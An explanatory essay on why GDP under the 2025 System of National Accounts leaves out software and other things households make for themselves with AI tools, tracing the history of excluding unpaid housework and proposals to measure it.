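# Why GDP can miss the value of what people make for themselves with AI

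## What GDP measures, and the case of a home-made app

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value added, in a year or a quarter, by the activities that a country's national accounts count as production. Governments use it to track economic growth, and economists often use it to assess the effects of a new technology. Nearly all paid work counts as production, but most of the unpaid work that people do for themselves at home does not. AI tools have made this omission more important because people now use them to write their own software, prepare their own taxes and plan their own affairs, and they sell very little of what they make this way.

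The rules for measuring GDP come from the System of National Accounts (SNA), which the United Nations' *The System of National Accounts (SNA)* describes as the internationally agreed set of recommendations for compiling measures of economic activity. The current edition, the 2025 SNA, replaces the 2008 SNA but keeps its basic theoretical framework. National statistical offices apply the rules with some local variation. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) applies them through its own version, the National Income and Product Accounts (NIPAs).

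### Value added, counted three ways

A firm's value added is the value of its output minus the value of the goods and services it used up to make it. In an example economy with two firms and one household, a hosting firm rents out server time and buys nothing from anyone. An app company buys $40 of that server time and sells the household a year's subscription to a budgeting app for $120.

| | Hosting firm | App company | Total |
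|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $40 | $120 | $160 |
| Purchases from the other firm | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| Value added | $40 | $80 | $120 |
| of which wages | $25 | $60 | $85 |
| of which profits | $15 | $20 | $35 |

The production approach adds up value added, $40 plus $80, to get $120. The spending approach leaves out sales between firms and counts only what final users bought, which is one subscription at $120. The income approach adds $85 in wages and $35 in profits, which also comes to $120. The income total must equal the spending total because everything the household pays becomes somebody's wage or profit at some stage (or, in a real economy, a tax).

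Total sales of $160 overstate GDP because they count the server time twice, once on its own and once in the price of the subscription. Gross output, which includes this kind of double counting, was $29.2 trillion for American industries in 2012, while GDP was $16.3 trillion, according to BEA's *NIPA Handbook*. In practice, the three approaches do not match exactly because statisticians use different data for each. BEA publishes the gap between the spending and income totals as a "statistical discrepancy".

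### The same product in three different places

The server time in the example is an intermediate input because a producer used it up within the year to make something else. The subscription is final consumption because a household used it to satisfy its own wants. Another category, investment, covers things that producers acquire and use for more than a year. Suppose a computer maker that buys nothing from other firms sells the hosting firm a $50 server that will last five years. The hosting firm will not use up the server within the year, so accountants count it as investment, and GDP rises from $120 to $170.

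An identity ties these categories together. The United Nations' *Summarizing, integrating and balancing the accounts*, a chapter of the 2025 SNA, sets everything supplied to an economy equal to every use made of it:

output + imports + taxes less subsidies on products = intermediate consumption + final consumption + investment + exports

Subtracting intermediate consumption and imports from both sides leaves total value added plus product taxes on the left, which is GDP. The right side becomes the familiar spending formula of final consumption plus investment plus exports minus imports.

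How GDP classifies a product depends on who buys it and how long they use it. If a household buys a one-year subscription to a budgeting app, the subscription counts as consumption. If a plumbing company buys the same subscription to keep its books, it counts as an intermediate input, which adds to GDP only through the price of the plumbing. If the company buys a program outright and uses it for several years, the purchase counts as investment. BEA counts most household purchases as consumption in the year they are made, even long-lasting ones such as a laptop or car, but it counts new houses as investment.

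### Prices, and values without a price

GDP in current prices, or nominal GDP, rises when people buy more and also when the same things cost more. To remove the effect of price changes, statisticians divide spending by a price index, the deflator, and call the result real GDP. If the household pays $126 next year for an identical app, nominal spending rises 5 percent, but the price index also rises from 100 to 105, so real output stays at $120 ($126 divided by 1.05). BEA counts an improvement in a product as an increase in its quantity, so if the app had become 5 percent better and that accounted for the whole price rise, the index would stay at 100 and real output would grow by 5 percent.

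Some production has no price. For part of it, the accounts include an imputation, which is an estimated value for something nobody paid for. The largest imputation in the American accounts is for housing. A tenant's rent is part of GDP, so if GDP left out owner-occupied housing, it would fall every time a tenant bought the house and stopped paying rent, even though the same people still lived there. BEA therefore treats home ownership as a small business and adds the rent that the owner could have charged a tenant. The United Nations' *Introduction* to the 2025 SNA stresses that the imputed activity is real and that only its value is an estimate.

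The housing entry follows the principle that GDP should not change merely because people arrange the same activity differently. This principle is not extended to a household that makes an app instead of renting one, though it might seem to apply. The United Nations' *Production account*, another chapter of the 2025 SNA, includes making software for one's own use in its list of productive activities, except, "by convention", when the makers are households.

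Even when a product has a price, the price measures only part of what the buyer gets. Suppose the household would have paid up to $200 a year for the budgeting app. It pays $120 and comes out $80 ahead. Economists call that $80 consumer surplus, the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. GDP leaves it out by design because it uses price as a proxy for value, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains. If the company halves its price to $60, the household's surplus rises from $80 to $140 while nominal GDP falls by $60. Real GDP stays the same, provided the deflator picks up the price cut, because the household still buys one subscription. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. National accountants routinely warn that GDP is not a direct measure of well-being. The United Nations repeats this warning in the SNA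 itself, while conceding that people widely use GDP as one anyway.

### The price of an unpaid hour

Home production is unpaid work that a household does to make goods or services for its own use. In 1965, the economist Gary Becker described households as something like small factories that combine purchased goods with their members' time. A home-cooked dinner takes groceries, the use of a stove and an hour of someone's time. GDP includes the groceries but not the hour of work.

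Economists usually distinguish such work from leisure with a test that Margaret Reid proposed in 1934, which counts an activity as production if someone else could do it for you. By this test, cooking is production but eating is not. The National Academies' *Home Production*, a chapter by a panel that advised on how the United States might account for unpaid work, adopts the test and then takes up the harder question of how to value an hour of such work, to which there are two standard answers.

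Replacement cost values an hour of unpaid work at the wage of someone hired to do it. That can be a specialist's wage (a roofer's for mending the roof, a gardener's for weeding) or a general housekeeper's wage for everything. Opportunity cost values the hour at what the person doing the work could have earned in that time. An hour of weeding therefore has the same value under replacement cost whoever does it, but under opportunity cost a surgeon's hour is worth far more than a student's, even if the student is better at weeding.

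As an example, the panel valued the yard work Americans did in 2002. It assumed that adults spent as long on outdoor cleaning, mowing and similar tasks as they had in a 1985 time-diary survey, which came to 10.78 billion hours over the year. Gardeners and groundskeepers earned an average of $10.48 an hour, so the work was worth $113 billion by replacement cost. Average earnings across the adult population were $20.87 an hour, so the same hours were worth $225 billion by opportunity cost.

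The panel preferred replacement cost, with a correction. An amateur plumber may take four hours over a job that a professional finishes in one, and a plain replacement-cost estimate would credit the amateur with four hours of professional work. The panel therefore proposed multiplying the specialist's wage by a factor *b* for the householder's productivity relative to the specialist's:

value of an hour = *b* × specialist's wage

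For making toast, *b* is close to 1. For plumbing it may be close to 0, and it was arguably negative for a professor the panel mentions, who got a plumber's snake stuck in the toilet and had to call for help. If the average householder did yard work at 60 percent of a gardener's pace, the $113 billion estimate would fall to about $68 billion. But nobody had measured *b* for the range of things people do at home, and the panel could say only that the right figure for yard work was probably somewhat below $113 billion.

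### The budgeting app

A person pays $120 a year for a budgeting app. One weekend, they spend five hours using a free chatbot to build a replacement that does the same job, describing what the app should do and testing the code the chatbot writes. The new app runs on a laptop they already own. They cancel the subscription, and they don't sell the new app or give it to anyone.

The price is close to what such apps cost. Kiplinger's *7 of the Best Budgeting Apps for 2026* lists the popular YNAB at $109 a year, and Engadget's *The best budgeting apps for 2026* lists Monarch Money at $100. It is also common to use a chatbot without paying. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) cites figures for May 2025 of about 15.5 million subscribers to OpenAI's standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, which means fewer than one user in twenty was paying. Free use still costs the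 chatbot's owner money, and paying customers may in effect cover some of that cost, but the standard accounts would not show the free use as household consumption. According to BEA's June 2026 research note, *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity*, services of this kind do not enter GDP consistently, and two of the bureau's economists have worked with a colleague at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia on an imputation for them.

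Craig Mod's essay *Software Bonkers* (2026), which Gruber (2026) quoted on the weblog Daring Fireball in March, describes how he built his own replacement for a decade's worth of financial software in about five days. Mod is a writer who has bank accounts in several countries and owes paperwork to accountants in the United States and Japan. He had been getting by with Quicken, a subscription finance program, along with Google spreadsheets, scripts and a Japanese accounting package whose output he had to convert for Quicken. He writes that Quicken often failed to connect to accounts with two-factor authentication, and that it silently lost data.

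He used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software by instructing an AI model, to build a program called TaxBot2000. It reads whatever files his banks produce, looks up historical exchange rates and matches the two ends of an international transfer even when the rate has shifted. It also organizes tax forms and hospital bills the way each accountant wants. He was cancelling Quicken, and TaxBot2000 runs on his own machine and would keep running if he gave up Claude Code, though a repair might cost him a few dollars in model usage.

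Mod's case is more complicated than the invented one. He has a computer science degree, calls himself an anomaly, and wrote the essay within days of finishing the first version, too early to know how the program would hold up over a second tax year. The essay is good evidence that one skilled enthusiast could do this in a week, but it doesn't show how many people do. Much of what the program tracks is business activity, including freelance fees, book sales and a paid membership scheme, and national accounts have different rules for software made by businesses and households. TaxBot2000 also isn't a copy of Quicken. Mod says no product on the market did what he needed and that his own program would be mostly useless to anyone else, so a statistician has no obvious price to compare it with.

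The budgeting app doesn't have these complications. Its maker could have kept a working subscription but chose to spend five hours making a program instead.

The person is at least as well off as before. What does GDP record, and should it record more?

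## Which household activities the national accounts count

GDP does not count a budgeting app that a person builds at home and keeps for their own use. Chapter 7 of the 2025 SNA explains the rule. It defines production broadly, then sets a narrower production boundary that determines which activities belong in GDP. The rule is in paragraphs 7.23 to 7.45 of the chapter's October 2024 consultation draft, which appears in the UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024), though the final edition may number them differently.

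### The broad definition

Paragraph 7.24 defines production as an activity that uses labor, capital, and goods and services to make other goods and services. A household, firm or other body must control the activity and take responsibility for it. Fish farming therefore counts, but the growth of wild fish stocks in international waters doesn't, because nobody manages it.

Goods are easy to recognize by this definition, but services can be hard to distinguish from other activities. The chapter uses the third-party criterion, essentially Margaret Reid's test, which counts an activity as a service if someone else could be hired to do it. Washing and looking after children qualify, but exercising doesn't, because a person can't get fit by hiring someone else to exercise.

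Most of what people now do for themselves with AI is clearly production, because they could pay someone else to do it. Software developers, accountants and travel agents sell the kind of work that a person does when they build an app, fill in a tax return or plan a trip with a chatbot's help. Studying is less clear. A learner could pay a tutor to explain the material and set exercises, so that part of self-teaching looks like production, but the learner can't pay anyone to remember the material for them.

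### The narrower boundary

GDP covers only some of the activities that pass this test. Under paragraph 7.26, services that household members produce for their own use drop out, except for owner-occupied housing and the work of paid domestic staff. Paragraph 7.27 lists what stays in:

- goods and services that producers supply, or intend to supply, to someone else, along with anything they make and use up in the process
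- goods that producers keep for their own use, such as home-grown vegetables
- knowledge-capturing products (stored information that people can use repeatedly, such as software, films and reports) that producers keep for their own use, unless the producer is a household
- the housing that owner-occupiers provide to themselves
- the services of paid domestic staff

The United Nations draft also gives examples of excluded services, including cleaning and decorating one's home, servicing one's own car, cooking and serving meals, teaching children, nursing sick relatives and driving family members around. National accountants leave these out mainly because they have little contact with markets and are hard to value. The same general rule excludes filling in one's own tax return, which isn't among the examples, and planning one's own trip, because both are services that a household performs for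 itself.

### Beer, furniture and solar power

A household that makes goods is producing in the SNA's sense even if it never sells them. Paragraph 7.33 lists common cases, including growing crops, gathering berries, collecting firewood, curing skins, bottling fruit, brewing beer, weaving cloth, making shoes and building furniture. Supplying water also counts. Cooking dinner at home doesn't, because the chapter treats preparing a meal as a service. Drying plums for the winter therefore counts as production but stewing them for dinner doesn't, although the plums themselves count if the household grew them.

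The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts (SNA) lists rooftop solar panels, household wind power and heat pumps among the ways households can produce goods for themselves. The older list in CISStat's *Production Boundary of the SNA*, a glossary from the statistical committee of the Commonwealth of Independent States, includes none of them.

*Households' production of electricity and heat* (2023), a note by the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts for the experts revising the SNA, sets out arguments on whether electricity is a good or a service. Electricity resembles a service because it is arguably intangible, is hard to store and mostly has to be used as it is generated. But people can own and transfer it, as they can a good. It needs wires and batteries to move around, much as a drink needs a bottle. By the SNA's definition, a service usually changes the condition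 of the person or thing that receives it, but electricity changes nothing for the consumer until a heater or other device turns it into something useful.

Almost all the European countries that discussed how to classify electricity in May 2023 agreed to treat it as a good. There was less agreement about heat, whose classification determines whether the heat from a household's own heat pump adds to GDP. When Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveyed 16 countries that July, eleven called heat a good, three called it a service and two saw features of both.

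A product can fall inside the production boundary and still be missing from published GDP. Under paragraph 7.34, countries should record a home-made good when the amount is large relative to the country's total supply of that good, and otherwise it may not be worth estimating. A hobbyist's chair counts as production, but a country with a large furniture industry has little reason to estimate the value of such chairs.

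### Paid staff and home repairs

Household work counts toward GDP when a family hires someone to do it. If a family pays a housekeeper to cook, the housekeeper's wages count as output. The groceries count separately as household consumption because accountants can't easily tell which ones the housekeeper used. Payments to family members don't count, so a child's pocket money for washing the dishes is left out of GDP even if the parents call it a wage.

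Home repairs are more complicated because the SNA treats owner-occupiers as their own landlords. Decorating and small repairs that tenants also do are services for the household's own use, and GDP excludes the unpaid work. Larger repairs, such as replastering a wall or mending a roof, count as part of the owner's business of providing housing. Major renovations and extensions count as investment.

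Suppose an owner-occupied house would rent for $12,000 a year, and everything the owner buys for it comes from domestic producers. GDP includes the $12,000 as imputed rent. Replastering a wall is an intermediate input to housing, so the imputed rent already covers it. GDP therefore includes $12,000 whether the owner pays a plasterer $1,000, including $200 for plaster, or buys the plaster and does the work. Paying a painter to paint a bedroom is household consumption, which is added to the rent. If the painter charges $1,000, including $200 for paint, the total is $13,000. If the owner does the painting, GDP adds only the $200 of paint, for a total of $12,200, and leaves out the unpaid work.

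### Software that a household keeps

An app is more like the beer than the dinner. Under the chapter's definition, nobody can own most services or trade them separately from the work of producing them. A haircut, for example, is over once the barber has finished. But people can own knowledge-capturing products, such as apps, and can store them, use them repeatedly and sell them later. According to paragraph 7.22, these products have many of the characteristics of goods. The paragraph leaves open whether accountants should record a given product as a good or a service, but it rules out a third category.

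If the rule for goods applied to home-made software, the budgeting app would count as production. Software is arguably a clearer case than electricity, since its owner can keep it on a laptop for years. Only the household exception in paragraph 7.27 excludes the app. The exception applies "by convention", meaning that national accountants agreed on it rather than deriving it from a definition, and the paragraph gives no reason for it. When a plumbing company writes a bookkeeping program and uses it for several years, however, the program counts as an investment, and GDP includes an estimate of its value.

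The exception also covers other things that people make with AI and keep, such as a family history, an illustrated story for a child or a detailed report on which car to buy, as well as ordinary family photographs kept at home. In a draft of the SNA's chapter on digitalization, however, the UN Statistics Division classes AI systems themselves as a special type of software and encourages countries to report them separately. A chatbot can therefore appear in the accounts as an asset of the company that owns it, while an app that someone builds with it at home does not appear. Under the same draft, a person who lets a free online service collect their data has not produced anything either.

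The 2025 edition carried the software exception over from 2008, and the CISStat glossary has it in the same words. The exception attracted little attention during the revision. The UN Statistics Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* counts 47 comments on the chapter from 19 respondents and records no substantial concerns about the carried-over text. The broader exclusion of household work has critics, however. *Time-use and economic activity* (2025), a British discussion paper, treats it as a problem the revision left unresolved, because technical change often moves productive tasks out of the money economy and into homes.

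### Software that leaves the household

If the maker sells the app, it counts, because the national accounts include all production for sale, whoever does it. A part-time developer who sells copies from home is running a small business, and its value added belongs in GDP even if statisticians have trouble finding it.

If someone gives the app away, the national accounts leave it out, even if thousands of strangers use it. Paragraph 7.27 alone would include the app, because it covers all goods and services that producers supply to others, whether or not they are paid. But under paragraph 7.45, accountants assume that anyone who creates videos, images, text or audio without being paid does so as a leisure activity, which is outside the boundary. The same paragraph extends this treatment to open-source software, whose code anyone may use and modify.

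The status of open-source software therefore depends on who wrote it and why:

- If employees of a company, a government or a nonprofit institution write it as part of their jobs, their employer's investment in software should already include its value, estimated from what it cost to make.
- If a self-employed person writes it for commercial purposes, it is inside the boundary in principle.
- If unpaid volunteers write it, it is outside.

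If two programmers contribute equally useful code to the same free program but only one is paid for it by an employer, GDP includes only the paid programmer's work. The leisure assumption is also doubtful for some people it covers. A volunteer who spends weekends fixing security flaws that others have reported is doing work that companies pay for, and that work would pass the third-party test.

Reinsdorf and Ribarsky's guidance note, *Treatment of “free” Digital Products in the “core” National Accounts*, reports that the experts who considered free digital products saw no need to change the core accounts. They wanted only to clarify how to view such products, and they left further measures of the products' benefits to a satellite account, a set of figures linked to the national accounts that covers something GDP leaves out.

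An app that a freelancer builds to manage client invoices should count, though it is a borderline case. The freelancer's business may have no legal existence apart from the household, so the app could look like software the household made for its own use. But the SNA treats such a business as an unincorporated enterprise, and it places open-source software that such an enterprise writes for commercial purposes inside the production boundary. By the same reasoning, software that the business uses in its own work should count too, and it should count as investment if the business uses it for more than a year.

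Many home-made programs would serve both business and private purposes. When someone uses a car partly as a taxi and partly for family trips, paragraph 7.39 divides the purchase between investment and household consumption according to use. The UN Statistics Division's consultation report proposed extending this treatment to dual-use equipment in household businesses generally. If accountants applied it to software and knew about Craig Mod's TaxBot2000, they would count part of the program, because it handles freelance income and book sales as well as private finances.

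The table shows how these rules apply to a range of cases. "Counted" means the activity is inside the production boundary, whether or not a country estimates it.

| Activity | Treatment | Deciding paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking dinner for one's family | Not counted | 7.28 and 7.39: a service for own use |
| Paying a housekeeper to cook it | Counted, at the housekeeper's wage | 7.36: paid domestic staff |
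| Brewing beer at home | Counted | 7.33: a good |
| Building a chair | Counted | 7.33: a good |
| Generating solar power on the roof | Counted | 7.27 and 7.33: a good |
| Painting one's own bedroom | Not counted | 7.37 and 7.38: a small repair or decoration |
| Replastering a wall in a home one owns | Counted, as part of providing housing | 7.38: a substantial repair |
| Building an extension | Counted, as investment | 7.38: a major renovation |
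| Taking family photos and keeping them | Not counted | 7.27: a household's own knowledge-capturing product |
| Posting videos without payment | Not counted | 7.45: presumed leisure |
| Making an app for private use | Not counted | 7.27: a household's own knowledge-capturing product |
| Making an app and giving it away unpaid | Not counted | 7.45: presumed leisure |
| Making an app and selling it | Counted | 7.27: supplied to others |
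| Making an app for one's own freelance business | Counted, on the most natural reading | 7.27 and 7.45: production by an enterprise |

### Where countries depart from the standard

The SNA "does not have the power of law", according to the UN Statistics Division's *Consolidated List of Recommendations*, so national practice can differ from it. Countries are also still moving to the new edition. An announcement reposted by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, encourages them to implement it by 2029–2030.

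EU law requires member countries to follow the European System of Accounts (ESA). The version now in force, ESA 2010, uses much of the SNA's wording but covers fewer household goods. The European Commission's (2010) proposal for that version limited the coverage to the construction of dwellings and the production, storage and processing of agricultural products. The restriction goes back to the 1995 version, which treated all other home-made goods as insignificant in EU countries. Home-brewed beer is included because brewing counts as processing agricultural products, but a home-made chair is not. Similarly, in its definition of *Output produced for own final use*, France's statistical office, Insee, gives farm products as the only example of a good that households make and consume themselves.

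The proposal treated volunteer work similarly. It counted building a house or a church as production, because the work results in a good, but it did not count cleaning the church afterward.

Many countries haven't applied this principle to solar power. At the time of Eurostat's 2023 survey, only the Netherlands and Spain fully recorded the electricity that households generated for their own use. Portugal and Belgium recorded part of it, and the other twelve countries recorded none. In Spain it was only 0.5 percent of total energy production in 2020, but the Dutch estimate for 2021 was 6 percent, or €536 million.

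Austria and Germany planned to start recording the solar electricity that households produce for their own use in 2024, and France expected to follow in 2029. The remaining nine countries had no plans to do so unless the law required it. Most of their objections were practical, such as a lack of data or a belief that the amounts were too small to matter, and four of them noted that ESA 2010 did not explicitly require it. The 16 countries split evenly over whether to include small balcony panels, which often aren't registered with the electricity grid. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts concluded that these panels meet the conditions for inclusion but are probably impractical to measure.

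The United States departs from the SNA on home improvement. Soloveichik's *Do-It-Yourself Home Repair and Remodeling in GDP* illustrates the SNA's rule with two jobs. Tenants usually change their own light bulbs, so that work stays out of GDP, but a landlord would normally replace a faucet, so that work should count even when a homeowner does it. Despite this recommendation, BEA counted purchased materials and hired labor in home improvements but not the owner's own work, although it did count unpaid work by people building their own new homes.

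Suppose an American homeowner buys $4,000 of materials and spends 100 hours turning an attic into a bedroom. Investment rises by $4,000 under BEA's approach, but under the SNA's it should also include a value for the 100 hours.

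## Why unpaid household services were left out

The 2025 SNA gives several reasons for excluding the services that households perform for themselves, but none for excluding the software they make for themselves. The United Nations' introduction to the SNA calls unpaid household services the "one major exception" to GDP's coverage of what a country produces. The exception is older than the SNA, and at least one economist had estimated the value of housework before the profession agreed to leave it out.

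### From counting housework to leaving it out

In 1923, the American economist Willford King estimated the value of housewives' services. He counted the women aged 16 and over who mainly did unpaid housework and valued their work at the average income of a paid domestic worker. According to the National Academies, the total equaled 30.7 percent of market national income for 1909 and 25 percent for 1918. King's method was a crude version of replacement cost, and it left out housework done by men or by women with paid jobs.

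In *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920), the English economist Arthur Pigou limited national income to what people could measure in money. He noted that this had odd results. If a man marries his housekeeper or cook, national income falls, even if she goes on doing the same work. It also falls when factory laws move women from paid jobs to caring for their own families, because their wages are lost and the unpaid care isn't counted. When Britain began paying its members of Parliament, national income rose by about £250,000, although their work hadn't changed.

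Most national accountants followed Pigou, according to *Accounting for Household Production* (Landefeld, Fraumeni and Vojtech, 2009). Pigou adopted the practice of Britain's income tax commissioners, who counted what people bought with their incomes and the housing of owner-occupiers, but not the services people performed for themselves and their families. He called this compromise unsatisfactory, and wrote that bought and unbought services do not differ "in any fundamental respect". He settled for it because he thought that any definition narrower than the whole flow of goods and services would produce similar paradoxes, and that one that wide would mean giving up money as the measure. He reserved the right to use a wider definition when the narrow one got in the way.

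American statisticians made the same choice. In 1926, the Federal Trade Commission explicitly left housewives' services out of its estimate of national income. Simon Kuznets, whose work became the basis of the American national accounts, followed that precedent in his 1934 report to Congress. But he warned that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income as defined above" (quoted in International Panel on Social Progress [IPSP], 2026).

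In the same year, Margaret Reid argued that housework should count as production. Her third-party test doesn't depend on whether anyone pays for the work, so Pigou's cook is producing both before and after she marries her employer.

The methods behind modern GDP took shape in the 1940s. In 1941, the British economists James Meade and Richard Stone hired Phyllis Deane to apply their method to several British colonies. The method counted almost only goods and services that people bought and sold. According to Apolitical's *GDP doesn't include women's unpaid work but it should*, Deane worked in what are now Malawi and Zambia and concluded that excluding unpaid household labor was an error.

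The international standards for national accounts excluded unpaid household services. Diane Coyle's *Do-it-yourself digital* quotes a historical review by Bos, which found that successive editions of the standards were all meant as a practical tool for macroeconomic policy, not a measure of welfare. Coyle also cites Paul Studenski's 1958 history of national income, which reported that most scholars favored counting housewives' unpaid services in principle but had trouble valuing them fairly. BEA says that a lack of reliable data also influenced the international decision. The United States began collecting time-use data annually only in 2003.

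### Services that people consume as they produce them

The SNA's current reasons are in paragraphs 7.29 to 7.32 of the draft chapter that the UK Statistics Authority published. The chapter says that household services take considerable labor and contribute to well-being, but that they are self-contained and have limited effects on the rest of the economy, because people decide to produce and consume them at the same time. Someone who cuts their own hair, for example, can't then sell the haircut. By contrast, a farmer can wait until after the harvest to decide how much of a crop to eat, store or sell, and a household with solar panels can send spare electricity to the grid.

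Someone who cuts their own hair can't sell that haircut afterwards, but this doesn't mean household services have little effect on other producers. The chapter covers only the choices a household has after producing something. A barber's income depends on people's earlier choice between cutting their own hair and paying for a haircut.

Large amounts of work have moved between homes and businesses as people changed their minds about whether to do it themselves or pay for it. Coyle finds the SNA's reasoning inconsistent with the growth of paid household services since the 1950s. She also retells Gary Becker's example of work moving the other way, into the home. Once people had safety and electric razors, they shaved at home instead of walking to a barbershop and waiting. Barbers turned to cutting hair, and the recorded productivity of barbershops did not rise, although shaving had become much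 more efficient.

Time diaries show the scale of these movements. Landefeld and colleagues found that American women did 39.7 hours of household work a week in 1965 and 30.8 in 2004, while men's hours rose from 13.6 to 18.7. The surveys differed in design, so the exact changes are uncertain, but the time women spent cooking fell by more than half. Jonathan Gershuny's *Time-use and economic activity* describes a British case of work moving into the home. Domestic servants did perhaps 20 percent of all paid work in the 1920s, and households later replaced most of them with machines and their own unpaid labor. Gershuny expects households to replace highly skilled services with purchases of IT and AI during this century, though he has not yet measured this.

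### Missing prices

Households don't sell the services they perform for themselves, so accountants have no sale prices to value them with. The old text called it "extremely difficult" to estimate values that accountants could meaningfully add to monetary transactions. The 2025 revision softened this to "relatively difficult", although the next paragraph of the draft still refers to "extreme difficulty".

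Accountants already estimate the rent that homeowners would pay themselves, and they could similarly value unpaid household services using the wages of cooks, cleaners and childcare workers. The National Academies panel concluded that this would take only "mild straining", now that the United States has detailed data on wages and how people spend their time. Pyatt (1989), in *Accounting for Time Use*, points out that accountants can use opportunity cost when the market offers no close substitute for what a household makes.

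But replacement cost and opportunity cost can put very different values on the same hour of work. Even Gershuny, who opposes the exclusion, describes the prices attached to unpaid work as guesses, because they rest on arbitrary assumptions about its quality. According to Landefeld and colleagues, accountants feared that such uncertain figures would make the main accounts less accurate and less credible. This uncertainty is a good reason to keep the estimates separate from GDP, but not a good reason to skip them, and the SNA now encourages countries to publish them in satellite accounts.

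### Taxes and recessions

The SNA also argues that a household's decision to produce services for itself neither influences economic policy nor responds to it. The imputed values aren't flows of money, so on this view a change in the amount of housework does not change a country's tax revenue or exchange rate.

Taxes affect whether people do a job themselves, even though a government can't collect revenue from a statistical estimate. Suppose a homeowner earns $40 an hour, can work as many hours as they like, and paints as quickly as a professional who charges $36 an hour. Without an income tax, the homeowner can pay for an hour of painting with 54 minutes of work, so they are better off hiring the painter. A 25 percent tax cuts the homeowner's take-home pay to $30 an hour, and an hour of painting now takes 72 minutes of work to pay for. The homeowner is then better off painting the room themselves,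 and the government loses the tax it would have collected on both people's earnings. For this reason, Pyatt describes the tax system as a strong incentive to do things oneself. Pigou's example of the factory laws is another case of policy moving work into the home.

The SNA makes an exception for owner-occupied housing by counting imputed rent in GDP. The history of that exception suggests that accountants haven't applied the policy test consistently. Coyle thinks the decision was almost certainly pragmatic, because Britain, which had a large role in the postwar debates, taxed homeowners on imputed rent. Britain ended that tax in the 1960s, but GDP still includes the rent.

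The policy argument is more persuasive for recessions. People who lose their jobs may spend some of the extra time on housework, so household production can rise while market production falls. In a hypothetical economy, market output falls 5 percent, from $1,000 billion to $950 billion, while household output rises from $400 billion to $420 billion. The combined total falls only about 2 percent, from $1,400 billion to $1,370 billion. A finance ministry deciding how much to spend on unemployment benefits needs to see the 5 percent fall, because extra housework doesn't replace the wages people need to pay their mortgages.

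### Who would count as employed

The production boundary also affects employment statistics. The chapter cites guidelines from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, that define people as economically active if they take part in production that the SNA counts. Nearly every adult does some cooking, cleaning or childcare. According to the chapter, if all of that counted as production, almost the whole adult population would be economically active and unemployment would disappear from the statistics.

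Counting housework in output would make the unemployment rate useless if employment were still defined by the same boundary, but statisticians could use a narrower boundary for employment than for output. According to the chapter, they would have to return to the existing boundary to get meaningful employment figures. The employment problem is therefore a reason to separate the two definitions before changing GDP, but it has little bearing on whether housework is production.

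### The objection that GDP leaves out women's work

Feminist economists have long objected that national accounts leave out activities that women mainly perform, because the accounts include goods that households make for themselves but exclude most services. Coyle summarizes this argument as made by Marilyn Waring, a New Zealand economist and former politician who published a critique of national accounting in 1988, and by later writers such as Nancy Folbre. On their account, governments then make social policy without seeing much of the work it affects.

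In *Accounting for Care*, Folbre compares families with nature because both contribute to economic output without being paid. She opens with a remark by María Ángeles Durán-Heras, who argued that national accountants try less to measure the economy than to refine their measurements of the part they have agreed to look at.

Pyatt makes a related point about poor countries, where women spend much of their time cooking, making clothes and looking after children and the sick. As more of this work moves into the market, GDP rises even if people get no more of anything, so part of the measured growth is spurious. He also argues that being small relative to GDP is not a good reason to leave something out. A 10 percent change in the income of the poorest tenth of a population might amount to only about 0.1 percent of GDP, but it matters a great deal to those people.

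The statisticians in charge of the standard know about these criticisms. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a 2021 study of these statisticians in *New Political Economy*, found that staff at the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have a great deal of freedom in deciding how countries measure GDP. They consider the case for counting household services but reject it because of shared professional norms and economic ideas. They have, however, extended GDP to cover financial services and the informal economy, which are also hard to measure. The finding doesn't prove the statisticians wrong, but it suggests that the exclusion rests on a judgment about what GDP is for as well as on technical obstacles.

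### Hill's two totals

In *Do-It-Yourself and GDP*, the economist Peter Hill (1979) proposed a way to meet both sets of needs. He defined do-it-yourself activities as jobs that people can either do themselves or hire someone else to do. Most of these activities produce services, and GDP excludes those services. Hill argued that a country could in principle measure the final output of all goods and services, whether people sold them or used them themselves.

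Hill thought a total that included unpaid household services would track long-term changes in economic welfare better than GDP because it wouldn't change when work moved between homes and the market. Suppose two neighbors each look after their own children, and then each starts paying the other $25,000 a year to do it. GDP rises by $50,000. If accountants had valued the unpaid childcare at the same price, Hill's total would stay the same, as it should if the children get the same care. Hill also preferred his total to improvised welfare indexes because it would measure only output and have clear limits, while those indexes mix economic and non-economic variables in ways he considered arbitrary.

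But Hill didn't want to replace GDP. He wrote that the need for a measure of market output, or something close to it, was "still as strong as ever" for studying problems such as unemployment and inflation. Inflation depends partly on how much people are trying to buy compared with how much is for sale, and a dinner cooked and eaten at home is part of neither amount. In a recession, Hill's broader total would partly hide the fall in paid work, as in the invented economy above.

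Pyatt explains that Hill counted a household's goods and do-it-yourself services because they have market equivalents, which let accountants value them, if imperfectly. Hill left out sleeping, jogging and going to school because they have no such equivalents. A single job can also be part work and part leisure. Someone painting a bedroom, for example, may work slowly because they enjoy it. Pyatt cites Hawrylyshyn's suggestion that accountants count only the time a contractor would have needed and treat the rest as leisure.

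Pyatt would go further than Hill and put a value on every hour, including leisure, since an hour of jogging also has an opportunity cost. In his model, a person's total income is

total income = wage × all hours available + surplus from home equipment

The surplus here is the value of a person's output minus the cost of the labor that went into it. For someone who earns $20 an hour, the first term is $3,360 a week (168 hours at $20), whether they spend five of those hours building an app or watching television. A better tool for making software would therefore change Pyatt's total only through the surplus. This makes the total less useful than Hill's for tracking what people produce at home, though it fits the economic theory of how households divide their time.

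The two men agreed that, in practice, a country doesn't have to choose one total. If statisticians keep the components separate, anyone can add up the broad total for questions about welfare and the narrow one for questions about jobs and prices.

### Whether the reasons fit software

The SNA doesn't apply any of these reasons to software that households make for themselves, so how well they fit has to be inferred from its definitions. The argument that household services are self-contained fits such software badly. The budgeting app in the earlier example still works after its maker has stopped building it, and the maker can keep it, give it to a friend or sell it a year later. A farmer has the same sort of choice over a crop, and the SNA uses that choice to explain why home-grown food counts. In one respect the explanation suits the app even better than the crop, because the maker can sell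 a copy and keep using the original.

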